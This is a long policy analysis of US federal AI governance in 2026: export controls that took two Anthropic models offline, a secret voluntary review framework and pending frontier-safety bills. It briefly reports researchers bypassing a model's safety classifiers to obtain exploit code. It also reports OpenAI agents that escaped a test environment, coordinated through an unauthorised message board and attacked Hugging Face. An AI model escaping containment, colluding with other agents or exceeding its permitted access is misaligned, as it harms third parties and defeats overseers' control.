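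No official has published a legal basis for the request, and a request does not need one. An order would have been harder to justify, because the findings came from private laboratories and the government could not simply have classified them. It would probably have had to rely on contracts, export controls or an emergency declaration. The NSA got much of what it presumably wanted, since the companies reported the flaws early and limited who could see them. Their interests were close to the government's because their own systems also depended on the vulnerable methods. A company told to give up a profitable model might be less willing to cooperate.

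VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and he compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names neither the models nor his sources, so the extent of the practice is uncertain. In October, Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice.

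### How quickly policy changes

Biden's reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules for regular reports. California and New York used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in their own laws later that year. The AI Safety Institute also outlasted the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and it continued to test models under voluntary agreements with companies.

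The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to remove rules that slowed AI development. It also called for more adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The Decoder notes that the unpublished NIST exercise was the same kind of testing, and that the plan also told NIST to delete terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its guidance on AI risks. The plan listed tasks for agencies and created no new duties for developers.

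By May 2026 the administration was considering a much stricter policy, which would require government clearance before some AI models were released. Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model had raised fears that attackers would exploit software flaws faster. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the clearance requirement to the review of new drugs, according to National Law Review. Trump's order of 2 June instead made testing voluntary and ruled out a licensing requirement. Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

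Between those two events, Trump issued NSPM-11, which rescinded Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and the guidance based on it. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a classified annex. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) that the updated directive might radically change the American approach to AI in war. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

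The memorandum could both reduce and increase the risk that people lose control of AI. In it, Trump required national security agencies to use only AI that people can monitor and correct. However, a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model after delivery may need the government's approval before changing the model or switching it off. This protects soldiers from a supplier withdrawing its product during a war, but it could delay an urgent repair.

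### Should presidents govern AI this way?

The best argument for executive action is that agencies can respond to a discovery before the public or an attacker learns the details. They also have knowledge that Congress mostly lacks. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and deal with a sudden encryption crisis, and he judged its handling of the cryptography findings smart and proactive. Legislators could not easily have debated the flaw in public without drawing attention to it. In June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Congress as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections, so without executive action there may have been no federal action at all.

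But agencies that decide case by case give companies little idea of what to expect. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy", with few published standards, in which companies had to deal with personalities and politics as much as rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also clashed over how to respond to advanced models, while several of the administration's technology advisers were leaving or stepping back. Wide discretion also makes it easier for officials to punish a critic, which Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done.

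A president can withdraw an executive order in a day, which has some value in a field that changes as fast as AI. A compute threshold that made sense in 2023 may be useless a few years later. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe has to stay in place for many years, including under presidents who think the danger is exaggerated. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order. If Congress had put the requirement in a statute, repealing it would have taken majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster.

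## How did export controls take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Ten days earlier, President Trump had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

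### The order of 2 June

Trump's disclaimer was part of Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, and developers and officials jointly choose which "trusted partners" get a covered model before its general release.

The disclaimer applied only to the order's section on frontier models, and in a later section Trump preserved every power that agencies already had by law. The commerce secretary could therefore use any licensing power found in an older statute without breaching the order.

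### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in cyber defence.

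Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

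Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to act. The restriction covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

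The White House and Anthropic disagree about what came before the letter. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases, because nobody can yet build a model that resists every bypass.

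Anthropic later tested how much the Amazon technique added to what attackers could already do. All eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

The government has not published an assessment supporting the opposite view. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were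 extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had classified reasons or worried more about Mythos, which had weaker safeguards. On the public evidence, the bypass alone looks like a weak basis for an emergency order.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June, he lifted the remaining controls on both models.

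By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. In the letter lifting the controls, seen by Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also promised to look for security risks itself. Lutnick could require a licence again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

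Anthropic published its own longer list of commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing capacity for their research. Some of this continued work the company had done with the government for almost two years. That cooperation had been voluntary, but the department could now respond to a refusal by imposing a new licence requirement.

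### The legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. His department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler heads, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Lutnick cited two provisions, which lawyers at Mayer Brown analysed in an article on Mondaq:

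- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

Each provision applies only if the model is an item that the regulations cover and giving someone access to it is an export. The department had not taken either position before.

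The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required exporters to get licences for the weights of some models, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Lutnick's letter instead covered the models themselves, apparently as "technology". The regulations use that word for information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a machine. Lutnick did not say which item Fable or Mythos was required for. The definition does mention "models", but the Mayer Brown lawyers trace that wording back to at least 1996, before today's AI existed.

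The department's position on access was an even bigger change. When a customer uses Fable, the weights stay on the server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing the border without possession of the technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website after the June letter.

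The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in early July, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The Mayer Brown lawyers took the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked the power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because members of Congress sometimes propose a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The restriction applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for an engineer who learns how to build a missile part and can take the knowledge home. But someone who asks Fable to repair a piece of software learns very little about how to build Fable. The government would have a better case if it argued that the model's answers, such as working code for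 an attack, were themselves the dangerous technology. It would then need to explain why it restricted every answer, including help with recipes and tax forms.

The geographical scope also went beyond earlier practice. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. The Mayer Brown lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about their use by foreign military intelligence. But they knew of no precedent for using that concern to restrict users in countries such as Canada.

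In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in testimony in July that there had been no interagency review. He said that none was required, because is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This may be enough for section 744.22, under which BIS issues such letters, but it does not settle the question under section 4817, which contains the notice requirement.

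A court could have decided these questions in *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*. Legion, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

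Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims. Federal courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in effect. Legion could argue that the dispute is still live because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court, chose to comply with the export order and negotiate.

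### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to all customers on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos. It had shown the models to the government beforehand, and officials asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI agreed, and said it had given the government the names of the participating partners. That leaves open whether officials decided who was on the list or only received it. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted them.

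Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the change as "bad news" and posted that the process was not quite what his company considered optimal. OpenAI said it did not think such government control over access should become the long-term default, but it called the limited release the best route to wider availability. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

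Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had not been put under a licence requirement, so it could legally refuse. But it had watched the government take a competitor's main product off the market two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this an implicit threat to every frontier developer. Kessler came close to saying so when a congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward. He replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

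### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the beginning of August, as Trump's order had required. On 4 August they went over it with selected companies at the White House. Those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The administration decided not to publish it, so companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained.

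*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) described parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. It reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, which would involve several offices, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. That saves reviewers from testing a product that will change, but gives them little chance to influence how the company trains the model.

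The framework does not apply to open-weight models, and officials included a provision that nothing in it restricts such models after release. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A Chinese developer can therefore release a model with similar hacking abilities without going through the review. An American developer could also avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, but it would lose much of the income from selling access.

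In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted in October that the framework was still secret. He asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters for safety because, if the framework forbids such sharing, fewer independent experts will examine each model before release. Before releasing Fable 5, for example, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute test its safeguards alongside American officials.

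### Is this de facto licensing?

De facto licensing means that firms need government consent to release a model even though no law requires it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the United States now has such a system, and that it came from the combination of the Anthropic shutdown, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a similar argument from the political right on 26 June, calling Trump's order the start of an involuntary preapproval regime. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that companies faced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

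The description fits OpenAI and Anthropic well, because both waited for official approval in June before giving the public access. It fits the rest of the industry less well, because the framework leaves out open models and probably many companies with weaker systems. There is also little public evidence about releases since July. VandeHei's December report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models would strengthen Conner's case, but VandeHei did not name the models.

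Many critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a release. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a process defined by Congress. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects that one president can set the standards in secret, which would make it easy to favour a political ally. The Commerce Department's spokesman defended its speed, saying that officials had worked diligently for two weeks to protect security while keeping America in the lead.

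An article from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that BIS restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. Before an emergency shutdown, officials would have to set out evidence of broad, ongoing harm. They would send that evidence to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a ban. That would be a serious problem because CAISI relies on voluntary access. The proposed limits would also slow the government down in a real emergency, and requiring evidence of ongoing harm could prevent it from acting on a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

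### How far the power reaches

The executive branch can take a leading commercial model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, without a new law, a court order or a published finding. Export law gave Lutnick a claim to authority over foreign users' access, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship could comply with the same letter from Lutnick and keep serving Americans. The government would then need a different legal power to protect the country from domestic use of a dangerous model.

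A developer might also refuse to comply. No court has decided whether remote access to a model is an export, and a company with a strong financial reason to keep its product online could ask a judge to suspend the order. It is hard to predict how far judges would defer to the executive on national security. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin struck down one designation of Anthropic in August, writing that an empty appeal to national security is "not a blank check", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September. The old advisory opinions would help the company, because BIS would have to explain why it had changed its position.

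The June letter came after Anthropic had trained and released the models, so the government has not shown that it could use export controls to stop a training run. The ban on foreign employees came closest, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and would find it hard to continue work on their newest models without them. But an all-American team could continue, as could an AI system doing research inside the company. Export controls are therefore poorly suited to addressing loss of control, which could begin before any customer has access.

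Free speech law may limit the power further. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system in case they are. A free speech claim would probably be stronger for a developer that publishes its weights than for one that sells access to a model on its servers, because the First Amendment most clearly protects publishing. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public.

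## What can Congress do, and how much of it has it done?

Congress can require AI companies to test their models, report accidents or halt a training run, which a president can often only request. Its requirements must stay within constitutional limits, such as the protection of free speech. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any law that set safety duties for frontier developers, though members had drafted several. The November elections had changed which party decides which bills get a vote.

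### The powers of Congress

A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. A statute binds companies, agencies and the president. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is one of the few federal statutes aimed partly at AI. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes, within 48 hours of the subject's request.

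Congress also controls what agencies spend. It usually authorises a programme first, then decides each year how much money to provide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but CAISI would get none of that money until Congress also passed a spending bill. Congress can also forbid spending. For instance, it could bar the Commerce Department from using its budget to restrict an AI model through an export control letter unless officials had first made a written finding.

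Members attach AI measures to the NDAA, the defence policy law, because Congress passes it every year. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organised federal AI research and set a legal definition of AI that later bills use. Trump vetoed that NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and ordered a Pentagon steering committee to study more advanced future AI. It also wrote into law limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which had previously rested on an order by Biden. These provisions mostly concern the military and China, and none sets safety rules for American developers. In November 2026 members of both parties were trying to use the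 next NDAA to limit chip sales.

The Senate votes on nominees for senior posts, including the commerce secretary, who took two Anthropic models offline in June. A simple majority decides, so from January Senate Democrats can reject a nominee without Republican help. Congress can also exempt some posts from this vote. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main House bill on frontier AI safety, would let the commerce secretary appoint the official in charge of AI security without a Senate vote.

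Committees can issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents), but the majority party controls them. In August 2026, 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Others wrote to the executives for more information. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported that neither chief executive had publicly responded. From January, Democratic committee chairs can compel an answer, though a witness who refuses may delay it for months in court.

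Congress can also override state law, a power called preemption. A president cannot do this alone unless an existing statute allows it. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Congress for a single national standard. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws he considered onerous. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

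### Why most bills fail

A House bill goes to every committee with authority over part of its subject, and any of them can delay it. The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act covered research, schools, jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. It would have gone to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of these bills passed the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

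Bills that get through committee still need time on the floor, which the speaker controls in the House. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Senators can skip that vote by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. They can also pass some tax and spending measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure whose rules exclude most regulation.

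The president can veto any bill Congress passes. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber agree. Any unfinished bill expires when a Congress ends, and its sponsors must introduce it again in the next one. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The votes in January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterms left Democrats with a majority of 259 to 173 over Republicans in the House, with three seats not yet counted, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate numbers add up to 100, so the Democratic figure must include independents who sit with them.

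House Democrats will be able to pass a bill even if 41 of the 259 vote against it, because a majority is 218. In the Senate, Democrats will need four Republican votes to end debate. Overriding a veto at full attendance takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The number of House Republicans needed would fall to 28 if Democrats won all three uncounted House seats.

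Winning four Republican votes in the Senate looks achievable. Josh Hawley of Missouri already supports mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Ted Cruz of Texas and the Republican leader, John Thune, have been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic AI risk. Overriding a veto is much less likely. Only three Republicans have signed on to the FRONTIER Act in the House, and eight belong to the new AI safety caucus.

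Any important AI law therefore probably needs Trump's signature. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In the legislative framework it published in March, the White House also opposed a new federal body with broad power to regulate AI. But it wants Congress to override state AI laws, which requires Democratic votes. Obernolte and Trahan built their draft around exchanging limits on state law for federal safety duties on developers.

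### What Congress has done since 2025

Congress's clearest vote on AI regulation was against a ban on state AI laws. In 2025 Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of a budget reconciliation bill, and Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in the Senate version. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they would lose. The senators also did not agree on any federal rule to replace the state laws. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to put a ban in the NDAA and gave up in December, shortly before Trump signed his order.

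Concern about AI among members of Congress grew faster than their legislation on it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

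In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Two research groups, Redwood Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research, reviewed the incident. They found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

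Pressure on Congress peaked in September. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they also supported slowing down. Trump called the fears a "hoax" on 14 September and argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies.

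Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders the next day, asking for immediate legislation on oversight, security and transparency. They pointed out that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack on Hugging Face for roughly a week. Johnson then cancelled Thursday's votes, so the House began its election recess a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

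The Senate came closer to acting, but one senator's objection blocked the bill. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable standards and see new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much power and did nothing about conflicting state laws. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". The same day, technology executives had lunch with Trump and Johnson at the White House, and Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

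Some critics blame industry money for the delay. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that members of the House Democrats' five-person AI commission received unusually large support from donors and campaign groups linked to AI. One such group, Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million in a congressional primary to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. The spending may well discourage other candidates. But industry money doesn't fully explain the commission's behaviour, because its co-chairs rejected the Great American AI Act draft, which two technology trade associations supported.

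### The main proposals

The two proposals by Obernolte and Trahan would regulate frontier developers, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most capable systems. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

| Proposal | Main duties | Trigger | Enforcer | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plan, reports on new models, outside audits every six months, incident reports within 15 days | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; the fullest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | CAISI, the US attorney general and state attorneys general | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
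| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plan, reports on new models, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours; officials can suspend a model | Same compute threshold; duties grow with revenue and AI spending | Commerce Department, the US attorney general and state attorneys general | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Evaluation by outsiders, who need no licence | Government can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Overrides some laws; Anthropic is rewriting the wording |
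| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause on advanced AI | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity | New cabinet-level agency | Unclear |

Critics of the Great American AI Act draft objected mainly to its effect on state law. Labour and consumer groups opposed the draft, and the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). DLA Piper found that the wording could override three state laws on frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Some in the industry disliked the audit and data-sharing requirements (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A less noticed clause would bar any government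 from using information that a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the activity the information describes. This might encourage companies to share more, but officials who learned of a danger this way would need other evidence before they could act on it.

The sponsors kept most of the safety duties in the FRONTIER Act and divided developers by size. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, probably including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must also hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the plan is good enough. The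 annual auditor only checks whether the company follows the plan.

The standard for that judgement is fairly permissive. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. The developer also hires its own assessor, though the Commerce Department would write rules against conflicts of interest. The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 11% of the annual AI spending of a company at the $10 billion threshold.

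Obernolte and Trahan also changed the definition of an incident. Their June draft included any failure of a model's safeguards, which would probably have covered the bypass that Amazon found in Anthropic's Fable 5. Their July bill dropped that category and added cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The new definition covers loss of control better, but the government would not learn of many weak safeguards until someone was hurt.

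The most important new power in the July bill is an emergency order that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would reach much further than Lutnick's export letter to Anthropic, which restricted only foreigners' access to finished models, but it would also come with more conditions. The secretary would have to give reasons, notify four congressional committees within three days, and normally let the company fix the problem before issuing an order. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, but could be renewed.

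Companies would still have little protection at the start, because no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had made a final one, except on constitutional claims. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so a similar one could begin and end before a judge considered whether it was justified. Anthropic's bill would instead require officials to persuade a court before blocking a model. A hearing beforehand would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

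Obernolte and Trahan also tried to stop presidents from getting around these limits. Under their bill, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That wording is broad enough to cover some informal pressure as well as formal orders. But an administration could avoid the requirement by giving another reason, such as the foreign intelligence risk that Lutnick cited in June.

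Trahan has since been revising the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would probably please more Democrats, but it offers much less to Republicans who want one national rule.

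Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might find that models already on sale meet the first definition, and the ban would then apply to them. The sponsors would also pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had written safety rules, and would seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) considered the bill's support uncertain because the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced it. The bill addresses loss of control more directly than the others, but it has little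 chance of getting past this White House.

### Plans for the new Congress

On 19 November, House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas or advance a bill. This one plans to write and endorse legislation, and to call in developers, experts and officials after a serious AI incident (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). It also gives members outside the responsible committees a way to take part in AI policy.

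Seven of the caucus's 26 other founding members are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes this as notable given the White House's opposition to AI regulation. Obernolte and Casar have both joined, although Casar wants to ban systems that Obernolte would regulate. The caucus may therefore find it easier to agree on briefings and incident reports than on whether companies should build more powerful AI.

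Democrats disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. A select committee, with members drawn from several existing committees, could hold hearings on AI as a whole. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out. Semafor then reported that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Unless Congress creates a new committee, AI bills will continue to go through the committees that delayed them in 2026, and even if it does, the existing chairs might refuse to give up control of the legislation.

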